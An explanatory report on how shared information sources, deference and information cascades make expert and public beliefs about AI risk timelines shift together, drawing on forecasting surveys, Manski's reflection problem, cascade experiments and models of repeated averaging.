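# How Shared Information Sources Move Expert and Public Beliefs About AI Risk Together

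## What counts as a shared shift in belief about AI risk

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as it had historically. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of these forecasters had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

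A shared shift in belief occurs when several people revise the same belief in the same direction within a short time. This report covers shifts in beliefs about AI risk, the possibility that AI causes serious harm, from lost jobs and cyberattacks to human extinction. Outsiders tend to treat agreement as confirmation, and sometimes it is. But if a hundred people agree because they all trusted one report, their agreement is closer to one check on the conclusion than to the hundred checks they would have provided by each examining the evidence.

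### Timelines, risk estimates and salience

People who say that opinion on AI "has shifted" may mean any of three things. One is a change in AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of it happening. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* when "high-level machine intelligence" would become feasible, defining it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

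A risk estimate is a probability of harm and need not specify a date. In the same 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and the second survey came after more than two years of further AI progress.

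Salience is how much attention people give an issue, as distinct from what they believe about it. Gallup (2026) measures it every month by asking Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and letting them answer in their own words. Someone may start naming AI after a week of headlines without changing their views about when powerful AI will come or what it will do.

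A change in one of these is weak evidence of a change in the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that answers some of the same questions repeatedly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, its AI experts raised their estimate of how much AI will change society by 2040. In the spring round, 57.5% of them also expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, so most did not expect a bad effect even though the group expected a larger one.

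Some apparent shifts come from the way researchers measure opinion. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group put even odds on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. When the researchers asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date with even odds moved to 2116. Anyone who compared answers to one wording in one year with answers to the other wording in the next would mistake the effect of the wording for a large shift in belief.

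An average can also move because different people are answering. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, avoids this problem by tracking named individuals who forecast the arrival of AGI more than once. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary and the post treats several similar ones as equivalent. Most of these people's forecasts moved to later dates during 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it to an earlier date. This is better evidence of a shared shift than a change in the average would be, although the author picked whom to include.

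### The groups concerned

AI researchers know the technology at first hand, but Grace and colleagues caution that these researchers' expertise is in AI research, not forecasting. Professional forecasters regularly make numerical predictions about future events. They include superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and small teams such as the AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and colleagues. Commentators and journalists pass these specialists' claims on to everyone else. Officials write rules and spend public money, often relying on other people's technical judgment. The public takes part mainly through polls, votes and what people choose to buy and use.

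The groups move by different amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate the social impact of AI in 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both rounds, nine months apart, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between superforecasters and experts about halved, while the gap between the public and experts grew slightly.

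Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. So when forecasters bring their dates forward together, part of the reason may be that their original dates were too late.

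### Independent impressions and deference

Much of what anyone believes about AI comes from other people. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) defines an independent impression as what a person would believe if they gave no weight to others' opinions. It can reflect other people's reasons, to the extent that the person knows them and finds them convincing, but not the mere fact that those people hold a view. An "all-things-considered belief" also takes into account who disagrees and how much the person trusts their judgment. People move from the first to the second by deferring, which means adopting another person's view, wholly or in part, because they trust that person.

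Suppose Marta, an actuary, reads about recent AI models and concludes that AGI will probably arrive around 2045. Her friend Tom, who works in the field, thinks 2031. Marta finds no mistake in her reasoning, but Tom knows more, so she settles on 2038. Her independent impression is still 2045, and her all-things-considered belief is 2038. If she tells a dinner party "2038" without explaining how she got there, a guest who has already heard Tom's 2031 will count two separate opinions, even though Marta's date averages her own estimate with Tom's. If Tom had instead shown her a calculation, and she had checked it and found a mistake in her own reasoning, her new date would be an independent impression even though the calculation came from him.

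Nothing is wrong with Marta's deference. Aird advises people to act on their all-things-considered beliefs, but to track their independent impressions separately and say which of the two they are reporting. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, similarly describes a person who accepts that the experts are probably right but to whom the original view still seems right. It argues that such leftover inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

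In practice, it is hard to tell whether arguments or trust in the speaker changed someone's mind. In the discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a forum post of October 2022, one commenter observed that a listener who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may believe the reasons were persuasive when they actually trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments. People's own accounts of why they changed their minds are therefore imperfect evidence.

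### Four reasons why beliefs move together

A common shock is one event or piece of evidence, such as the release of a striking new model, that many people see and respond to separately. If a common shock explains a shift, people who have no contact with one another should change their beliefs at about the same time, soon after the event, and in proportion to how much it surprised them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's response to METR's study fits the last of these predictions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds its own development), Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the study had moved many people towards shorter timelines. He made only minor changes to his own, because he had already made major ones.

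Beliefs can also move together through reliance on a shared source, when many people take the same belief from one outlet, forecaster or commentator. In that case, people who follow the source should move and others should not. Those who move should repeat the same figures, including any mistakes, and a correction at the source should bring them all back. METR's estimate of a doubled pace appeared in a story by the news agency AP (2026) on the day of publication, in Mowshowitz's commentary four days later, and in Lifland and colleagues' forecast the day after that. Those who repeated the figure could not fully check it, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's staff saw that evidence directly inside Anthropic, so the episode was partly a common shock, but everyone outside had to rely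 on METR's judgment of it.

People may also change their views because others have changed theirs. Copying others can be sensible. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, cites a model by John Conlisk in which imitating better-informed people is the best choice when working things out for oneself takes a lot of effort. If people are copying one another, they should change their views after their acquaintances do, and views should keep shifting after the news stops. Opinions should also cluster. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, people follow those before them whatever their own evidence suggests.

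Finally, a group may penalize disagreement. Manski's survey of earlier work includes several models in which groups punish members who depart from their norms. If this is happening, the statements people make under their own names converge while their anonymous answers stay spread out. When the penalty disappears, stated opinion can swing back quickly without any new evidence. This is the only one of the four explanations under which people need not have changed their beliefs.

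### The reflection problem

How closely the members of a group move together does not show whether the group's average opinion influences them. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), by the economist Charles Manski, calls this the reflection problem. A person and their mirror image move together, and an observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell from the movements alone which was causing the other to move. Similarly, a group's average opinion is made up of its members' opinions, so each member will resemble the average whether or not it influences them.

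A simplified form of Manski's model shows how deep the difficulty goes. Let y be the change in one person's belief, z the evidence that reaches that person, and m the average change in the person's group. Then

y = βm + γz

where γ is the person's own response to the evidence and β is the pull of the group. With β at zero nobody influences anybody. Now let everyone in the group receive the same evidence. Everyone then moves by the same amount, so y equals m, and solving for it gives

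m = γz / (1 − β)

Suppose one piece of evidence (z = 1) leads a group of forecasters to bring their dates forward by 12 months. Each may have responded directly by the full 12 months (γ = 12), with no influence from the others (β = 0). The same shift would result from a direct response of 6 months with a group pull of 0.5, or 3 months with a pull of 0.75. No amount of data on the forecasts can separate these cases, because the data determine only the ratio of γ to 1 − β, which is 12 in each. The difference matters when the next piece of evidence reaches only some of the forecasters, because the others will then move only if the group influences them.

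The model makes the researcher's task easier by assuming that no unrecorded event affects the whole group at once, and that the researcher knows which group each person looks to. Manski proved that researchers cannot identify those groups from data on behaviour. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. They might have learned from one another, read the same things, or had similar training, and the gap alone is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

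Manski's 1991 text lists three kinds of evidence on social influence: controlled experiments, people's statements about their reasons, and observed behaviour. He judged only observed behaviour, taken alone, too weak for strong conclusions, and he did not conclude that social influence is a myth.

### Clues that help to separate the explanations

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. A belief that changed before a report appeared cannot have come from the report, which rules out that explanation for Mowshowitz's earlier revisions. Timing is weaker evidence that a report did influence a belief. Manski noted that studies of social effects assume delays ranging from none to a generation, usually without evidence. In the five days between METR's study and the new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues had time both to run their own models and to read everyone else's reactions.

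The reasons forecasters cite help identify a shared shift when those reasons are specific. Lifland and colleagues called METR's study the single biggest source behind their revision, which is direct evidence of a shared source. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed new test results and newly released models among its reasons for an earlier revision. It also gave a little weight, separately, to some respected company researchers' expectation of automated AI research soon, a form of deference that few people list so openly.

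If researchers outside the network, who never read the same newsletters or attend the same meetings, change their beliefs as much as those inside it, copying is not needed to explain the shift. But outsiders who saw the same evidence are hard to find. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the specialists' beliefs shifted while the public's hardly moved. The public may have missed the new models as well as the specialists' conversations, so a common shock from the new models and copying among specialists explain the difference equally well.

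A natural experiment gets closer to an answer because an accident unrelated to people's existing beliefs, such as a website outage or news breaking halfway through a survey, determines who sees a piece of information. The institute's spring 2026 round ran from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May, METR published a new result showing that an Anthropic model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert just over three hours, about twice the task length at the survey's start. Only panellists who answered after publication could have seen the result, so comparing them with earlier respondents would estimate the effect of the news, provided that people who answer a survey late resemble those who answer early.

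## How copying others can start a cascade

People who reason correctly and have their own evidence can still agree on something false because they watched one another decide. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch independently published another that year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on these models.

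### The model, person by person

Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Researchers decide one at a time whether to sign a letter calling for its withdrawal. Each has privately tested the model, and each test has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The result is that researcher's private signal, the evidence a person holds independently of what others say or do. Researchers can see who has already signed or declined, but not each other's test results. Their only aim is to sign if the model is dangerous and decline if it is safe.

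They combine their evidence with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. A "dangerous" result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a "safe" result divides them by the same amount, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged.

Asha goes first. Her result is "dangerous", so she puts the probability of danger at 70% and signs. She would have declined with the opposite result, so everyone can work out her result from her choice.

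Bruno sees Asha's signature and infers that her result was "dangerous". If his own result is also "dangerous", the probability of danger is 84%, and he signs. If it is "safe", the two results cancel out and he is undecided. This example assumes that undecided people follow their own test, so he declines. Either way, everyone can infer his result from his choice, as they could with Asha.

Clara finds that Asha and Bruno have both signed, but her own result is "safe". She knows of two results for danger and one against it, which makes danger 70% likely, so she signs anyway. If her result had been "dangerous", the probability would have been 93% and she would also have signed, so her signature is no evidence of what she found.

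Dev sees three signatures but can infer only Asha's and Bruno's results. He is in the same position as Clara, so he signs regardless of his own test result, and so does everyone after him. The information cascade began with Clara because she was the first person whose own test could not change her choice.

If Asha and Bruno had chosen differently, their results would have cancelled out, and Clara would have started afresh as if she were first. People therefore decide in pairs until some pair agrees. Writing p for the accuracy of a test, both members of a pair are right with probability p², or 49%, and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², or 9%. In the remaining 42% of cases the next pair starts again. So a cascade is right with probability

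p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%

There is only about a 1% chance that the two people in each of the first five pairs disagree with each other, so a cascade has almost certainly begun by the time ten people have decided.

Clara is right to copy, because it gives her an 84% chance of being correct, compared with 70% if she relied on her own test. But if 25 researchers each voted by secret ballot based on their own test, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. When Asha and Bruno agree and everyone can see it, the other 23 results never influence anyone, and accuracy stays at 84% however many more people sign. Economists call this an information externality, because each person makes the choice that is best for them and ignores how useful an independent choice would be to those who come later.

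### Order, expertise and the cost of checking

The same evidence can produce opposite outcomes depending on its order. If four researchers' results arrive in the order dangerous, dangerous, safe, safe, everyone signs, but everyone declines if the two "safe" results come first.

The accuracy of a cascade also depends on what undecided people do. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, they toss a coin. Bruno therefore sometimes signs even though his test came out "safe", and the people after him can't tell when he has done so. With tests that are right 70% of the time, the eventual cascade is right 75% of the time, compared with 84% if undecided people follow their own tests.

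Cascades are more likely to be wrong when each person's evidence is weak. If each test were right only 51% of the time, a cascade would be right about 52% of the time, even if undecided people followed their own results. A majority vote by secret ballot would still almost certainly be right if enough people voted. Copying therefore wastes the most information when each person knows little but the group together knows a lot.

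The group can also do worse when the first person is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose that Asha's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bruno and everyone after him now trust her result over their own when the two conflict, so the whole group relies on one test and is right 71% of the time instead of 84%. Some courts have guarded against this by having judges vote in reverse order of seniority. The Talmud describes this practice in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that US Navy courts still use a similar order.

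Finally, suppose that running the test takes a little time or money. If Bruno's test is no more accurate than Asha's, his result could at most cancel hers out, so he might as well skip the test and copy her. Clara can work out that he will do this, so she copies too. In debates about AI risk, checking usually takes time or money, and sometimes it is impossible, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

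### Why one disclosure can reverse a cascade

Once Asha and Bruno have signed, anyone who reasons correctly puts the probability of danger at 84%, and it stays at 84% however many people follow. Even a long cascade is therefore fragile. Suppose an outside laboratory publishes a test no better than the researchers' own, and the result is "safe". The probability of danger falls to 70%. The next researcher whose own result is "safe" then puts it at 50% and, being undecided, declines to sign. From then on, people's choices again depend on their private evidence.

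A more reliable disclosure can reverse the cascade at once. If the laboratory's inspection is right 95% of the time and finds the model safe, the probability of danger drops to 22%. A researcher whose own test result was "dangerous" would raise it only to 40%, and would decline to sign. When each researcher's test is 70% accurate, any inspection that finds the model safe and is right more than about 93% of the time can reverse the cascade, whether ten people or ten thousand have signed. If a thousand researchers had each followed their own test and most had signed, the same inspection would hardly change the probability of danger.

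The possibility that the facts have changed can break a cascade even if they haven't, because earlier choices become weaker evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which 100 people have all made the same choice, and there is then a 5% chance that the right choice has changed. The crowd's behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right choice changes. AI systems change every few months, so a cascade about what they can do should be easier to break than one about a fixed fact.

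*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically that dissenters can also break a wrong cascade. In its model, a few people ignore everyone else and act only on their own evidence. Nobody knows who these people are, but others can infer from the number of dissenters whether the cascade is wrong. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, 70% of these independent people will dissent from a wrong cascade and only 30% from a right one. The number of independent people needed is very small and grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. In practice, they must be willing to dissent in public, which is harder when others punish dissent.

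The prediction that cascades are fragile depends on people knowing that the later signers copied. If they think every signature is an independent judgment, they become more confident as more people sign, and a long cascade becomes harder to overturn than a short one.

### Laboratory tests

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. They privately showed each participant a ball drawn from the same urn, and participants then announced in turn which urn they thought the balls came from. Correct guesses earned money. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them. Many participants still departed from the rational choice, and according to Peres and colleagues, those who did often relied mainly on their own draw.

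A cascade in the laboratory does not prove that people reason as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran a further experiment to test whether cascades occurred for the reasons the theory gives. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than Bayes' rule did.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind and concluded that people copy too little. When following others was the best choice, participants earned on average 53% of what they could have, little more than they would have by choosing at random. They went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one, although doing so would have raised their expected earnings whenever the odds were better than even.

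Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, replied that Weizsäcker's analysis overstated the problem. He had estimated the value of each choice partly from the balls that participants happened to draw, although the researchers had told participants the true proportions. In four versions of the experiment, his method implied that the first person to guess should contradict their own ball, which is never sensible when there is nobody to copy. The 2012 paper used the true proportions and a dataset of 30,683 decisions that overlapped with his by about 95%. By its estimate, participants followed others in 60% of the situations where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's estimate of 44%, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid in those situations. When relying on their own signal was best, they did so 92% of the time.

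Both analyses found that people lean towards their own evidence, but the estimates of how strongly differ. Weizsäcker estimated that participants were as likely to contradict their signal as to follow it when the probability that it was wrong reached 68%, while the later analysis put this threshold at 61%. Clara thinks there is a 70% chance that her test misled her, which is not far above either threshold, so many real people in her place would refuse to sign. Their refusals would give later researchers evidence that is lost in the pure model. Cascades among real people should therefore start later and rest on more evidence than the model predicts.

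Other experiments suggest that people copy too much when the crowd is larger. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, had seven participants guess in public, one after another, while eight others watched and then guessed in private. Some of the watchers had signals that were right 86% of the time, compared with 67% for the people they watched. The public guesses never pooled more than about two signals' worth of evidence, so these watchers should always have trusted their own signal. But the average one sided with the crowd when at least four more public guesses went against their signal than agreed with it. Overall, they would have done better if they had seen no one else's guesses.

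This weakens the prediction that cascades are easy to reverse, because well-informed newcomers are supposed to reverse them. In a later version of the experiment, the watchers knew that computers programmed to reason perfectly had made the public guesses. They followed the crowd even more, and the researchers classed 44% of them as conformists, compared with 34% when other participants made the guesses. Trusting the competence of those who went before seems to make people more willing to disregard their own good evidence.

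Participants in all these experiments knew exactly how reliable their private signal was, but nobody knows how reliable their own judgment of AI risk is. People who doubt their judgment may copy others sooner than the participants did, and overconfident people may copy later.

### The Music Lab

To measure whether copying changes what a large group ends up believing or choosing, researchers need to see the same group form its opinion more than once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. The software randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned everyone else to one of eight separate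 "worlds", which all started from zero downloads. These visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the independent group. The hits also differed from world to world, and a song's market share varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Quality, as measured by the independent group's choices, did matter. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

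The researchers then repeated the experiment with a stronger social signal, listing the songs in order of popularity instead of in a grid. Success became more unequal and harder to predict. The more lopsided downloads made each world's preferences look clearer, but those preferences depended less on the songs themselves. Someone who saw only one world would have found its hits easy to explain afterwards.

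Nobody can observe how opinion about AI would have developed if a different forecaster had spoken first. But the Music Lab experiment suggests comparing people's independent judgments, collected before they see one another's views, with the group's final view. The independent judgments show how much of the agreement the evidence can explain by itself, and the difference is an estimate of what social influence added.

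The experiment tests the cascade model less strictly than the urn experiments do, because visitors could download as many songs as they liked and there was no correct answer. Salganik and colleagues describe the pattern as similar but not identical to an information cascade. Placing popular songs at the top may also have made people more likely to try them, whatever they inferred about quality. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a related experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole, so the evidence about quality still had some effect.

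The same mechanism can affect higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a kidney for transplant. Each kidney is offered to patients in order, so a patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead refused it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of US records that found strong evidence that patients treated earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse the kidney themselves. They didn't know whether earlier patients had refused because the kidney was defective or because it was a poor match for them.

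### Why coarse signals matter

A full cascade can happen only when people's choices don't reveal the evidence behind them. Clara signs whether she thinks the probability of danger is 70% or 93%. If she published her probability instead, Dev could work out her test result and would have three results to combine with his own. If every researcher did the same, the 25th would know all 25 results and be right about 98% of the time, as often as the secret ballot. The researchers could do this without publishing their test results, and they could still learn from one another.

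Offering more options than yes or no does not always prevent a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who can answer 0, ½ or 1, where 1 means that the claim is true, and who lose points equal to the square of their error. If signals are right 70% of the time, a person who follows their own signal and answers 0 or 1 expects to lose 0.3 points, while a person who answers ½ loses 0.25. The first person therefore answers ½ whatever their signal, and so does everyone after them. A group of well-informed people would look completely undecided, and nobody would learn anything from the others.

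When people can choose among five evenly spaced answers, the group's typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three, because each person's evidence is too weak to move their answer to the next option. The same can happen when forecasters round to the nearest 10%, because rounding removes small pieces of evidence that might be decisive together.

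A cascade can start even when people choose from a continuous scale, if only the exact answer earns a reward. In Banerjee's 1992 model, people choose any point between 0 and 1 and gain only if they find the one correct point. An earlier person may have found it, and nearby points earn nothing, so copying that person's choice exactly is better than adjusting it slightly.

Statements about AI risk differ in how much of the speaker's evidence they make visible.

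| Statement | What others can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Signing an open letter | One "yes" | The signer's probability and reasons, and usually the names of those who declined |
| Resigning in protest | A "yes" that cost the person something | Which evidence persuaded them, unless they explain |
| Endorsing a report or forecast | Agreement | Whether the person checked it |
| Choosing "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" in a poll | One of three answers | How close the person was to choosing another |
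| Publishing a probability, or a range of dates with odds | How strongly the person believes it | How much of it comes from deference |
| Publishing data and reasoning | The evidence itself | Anything the author left out |

Letters are a particularly poor way to pool information because someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% may sign the same text as someone who puts it at 60%. Readers also usually can't see who refused to sign. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model in which people see how many others adopted something but not how many considered it and declined. In that model, cascades can form only in favour of adopting, and in a large population one forms whether or not adopting is right. People who know roughly how many others had the chance to sign can do better, because they can treat a short list of names as evidence against the letter.

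A resignation is also a yes-or-no act, but it is more informative than a signature because someone who gives up a salary over a risk probably has stronger evidence, or stronger feelings, than someone who adds a name to a list. Going against the crowd can also suggest stronger evidence. If two tourists have chosen a restaurant and a third person walks past it to another, the third person may well be a local, so a lone dissenter can deserve more weight than the majority. However, in an experiment that March and Ziegelmeyer cite, participants who should sometimes have followed the minority tended to follow the majority anyway.

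Timing can strengthen a cascade. The basic model fixes the order in which people decide, but scientists choose when to speak. In one later model that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, each person privately knows how good their own evidence is, and the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting. Everyone waits until that person acts, and then all the others follow at once. An outsider would see a long silence and then sudden agreement based on one person's evidence, though a common shock could produce a similar pattern.

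### Where the theory stands

Explanations are the most detailed signals, but people usually pass on only part of what persuaded them. In an extension of the basic model, each person also learns the private signal of the person directly before them. Wrong cascades still occur, and some last forever. The same happens when asking people for their reasons takes a little effort, because at some point it is easier to copy the last person than to ask why they made their choice.

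Wrong cascades cannot last if there is always some chance that a person will receive extremely strong evidence, because eventually someone will have good reason to go against the crowd. Learning may still be very slow, and an observer might not be able to tell a group that is learning slowly from one that has stopped. Eventual learning would also be of little help to officials who have to decide on AI rules this year.

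When Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the theory in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, it covered much more than the 1992 cascade model. They conclude that learning from others can pool information efficiently but can also lead to inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour. Cascades are the extreme case, in which learning stops completely.

Several scholars have described the spread of ideologies, conspiracy theories and fears about new technology as information cascades. In the 2021 version of the review, Bikhchandani and colleagues agree that cascades can arise when people make the yes-or-no choice of whether to forward a news item. They consider it less obvious that cascades arise in beliefs themselves, which can vary by degrees. In the AI debate, this makes a full cascade more plausible among people who sign, share and endorse statements than among forecasters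 such as Lifland and colleagues, who publish dates and reasons. Those forecasters can still go wrong together by counting the same evidence several times.

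## How one source comes to be counted many times

Suppose 100 forecasters each publish an exact date for the arrival of AGI, along with their reasons. Information cascades rarely start when people reveal this much. But all 100 have read the same report, and each forecasts the midpoint between the report's date and the date from their own equally reliable analysis. If the report's date is four years too early, that error shifts every forecast two years earlier. Averaging the forecasts reduces the errors from the separate analyses, because those differ from person to person, but it does not reduce the two-year error.

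### The effective number of opinions

The correlation between people's errors, written ρ (rho), measures this overlap. It is 0 when one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when everyone makes the same error. Among the 100 forecasters it is 0.5, because the shared report accounts for half the variance (average squared size) of each person's error.

If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the average of N opinions has an error variance of

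σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of n independent opinions would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions, which is how many independent opinions the group is worth:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For the forecasters, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 1.98. Their average is roughly as reliable as the average of two equally skilled people whose errors are unrelated.

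| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the group. Another 900 readers of the same report would add only 0.02 of an opinion. If half of the original 100 had instead read an unrelated report of the same quality, each half would count as 1.96 opinions and the whole group as 3.92.

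The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that every pair of people is equally correlated. Because ρ is the correlation between people's errors, agreement alone does not reveal it, since people may agree because they are all right. Estimating ρ takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which show whether people tend to miss in the same direction. Such records can exist for forecasts of AI test scores but not for forecasts of human extinction, so any value of ρ for extinction forecasts is a guess.

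### Repeated averaging

Conversation can carry a source's influence far beyond the people who read it. In a model Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person starts with a numerical opinion. In every round, they replace it with a weighted average of their own current opinion and those of the people they listen to, using the same weights each time. If everyone listens to everyone else at least indirectly, and the opinions don't cycle forever, they converge to a single number, which is a weighted average of the starting opinions. A person's influence is the weight their starting opinion receives in that average. People become influential when influential people trust them, much as Google ranks a web page partly by the rank of the pages that link to it.

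Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when such a group reaches the truth, assuming that the starting opinions are independent and correct on average. They found that a large group converges on the truth if, and only if, the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as the group grows. Someone whose influence stays at 10% passes on a tenth of their own error to everybody, however large the group becomes.

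In a simple example, Ines writes a newsletter about AI for ten readers. She expects AGI in 2030, and her readers' dates average 2040. Every month, each reader moves halfway towards Ines's latest date, and Ines moves halfway towards the readers' average. After one month, Ines's date and the readers' average are both 2035, and the individual readers' dates get closer to 2035 over the following months. Counting all eleven original dates equally would have given 2039. Ines has half of all the influence on the result, and she would still have half with 10,000 readers, although an equal count would then give almost exactly 2040. If she ignored her readers, they would all move towards 2030, and their average would be less than a year away from it after four months.

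A much weaker hub is enough to stop a group from reaching the truth. Suppose each person exchanges views with ten friends and one famous commentator, and gives all these contacts equal weight. When links run both ways like this, Golub and Jackson show that a person's influence on the final consensus is their share of all the links, counting each link once for each person it joins. The commentator's share is one in twelve, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. The consensus can therefore be no more accurate than the average of 144 (12 squared) independent opinions.

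A source can influence people it never reaches directly. Golub and Jackson prove that a group goes wrong when a small set of members, fixed in size, keeps at least a minimum share of everyone else's attention, including attention that passes through intermediaries. Someone who has never heard of a forecaster may still follow a journalist who follows a commentator who follows the forecaster. How quickly a group agrees does not show whether it is right, because in their model a group can agree quickly or slowly on something true or false.

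### Persuasion bias

Averaging is reasonable the first time Ines's readers hear her date. Averaging again in the second month is a mistake, because her new date already includes their own dates and her old one, which they have taken into account. Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel (2003) called this error of treating repeated information as new "persuasion bias". According to *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), the three justified DeGroot's rule by assuming that people have an oversimplified picture of their surroundings, and stressed that the rule can be far from the best one in groups of limited size.

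Under persuasion bias, a person's influence depends on what they know, how many people hear them, and how often others repeat their view. A central figure is not harmful in itself. Once Ines has heard from all ten readers, she could publish the equally weighted average, 2039, and explain how she got it. If the readers adopted that date and stopped adjusting, the group would have counted everyone's evidence once.

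DeGroot's model leaves out new evidence, changes in whom people trust, and people who refuse to change their minds. Its prediction of eventual consensus also depends on how people communicate. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) models people who speak once each, in order, and who wrongly assume that each earlier speaker relied only on that speaker's own evidence. Early speakers then gain undue influence, and the group often ends up divided.

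### Do people notice the repetition?

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people count a shared source several times even when they know exactly how it reached them. Correlation neglect means treating reports that share an origin as if they were independent. In the main experiments, at the University of Bonn, participants guessed the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for more accurate guesses.

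Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives B's estimate, and the same method gives C's and D's, so both groups had the same information. The best guess was the average of the four estimates, 7.75. A person in the second group who averaged the four numbers they saw would guess 9.88, which gives too much weight to A's estimate.

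The median guess was 8 in the group that saw independent estimates and 9.1 in the group that saw blended ones. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups differed significantly in the direction that double-counting would produce. Correlation neglect cost participants about €2.70 each, almost half of what they typically earned for accuracy.

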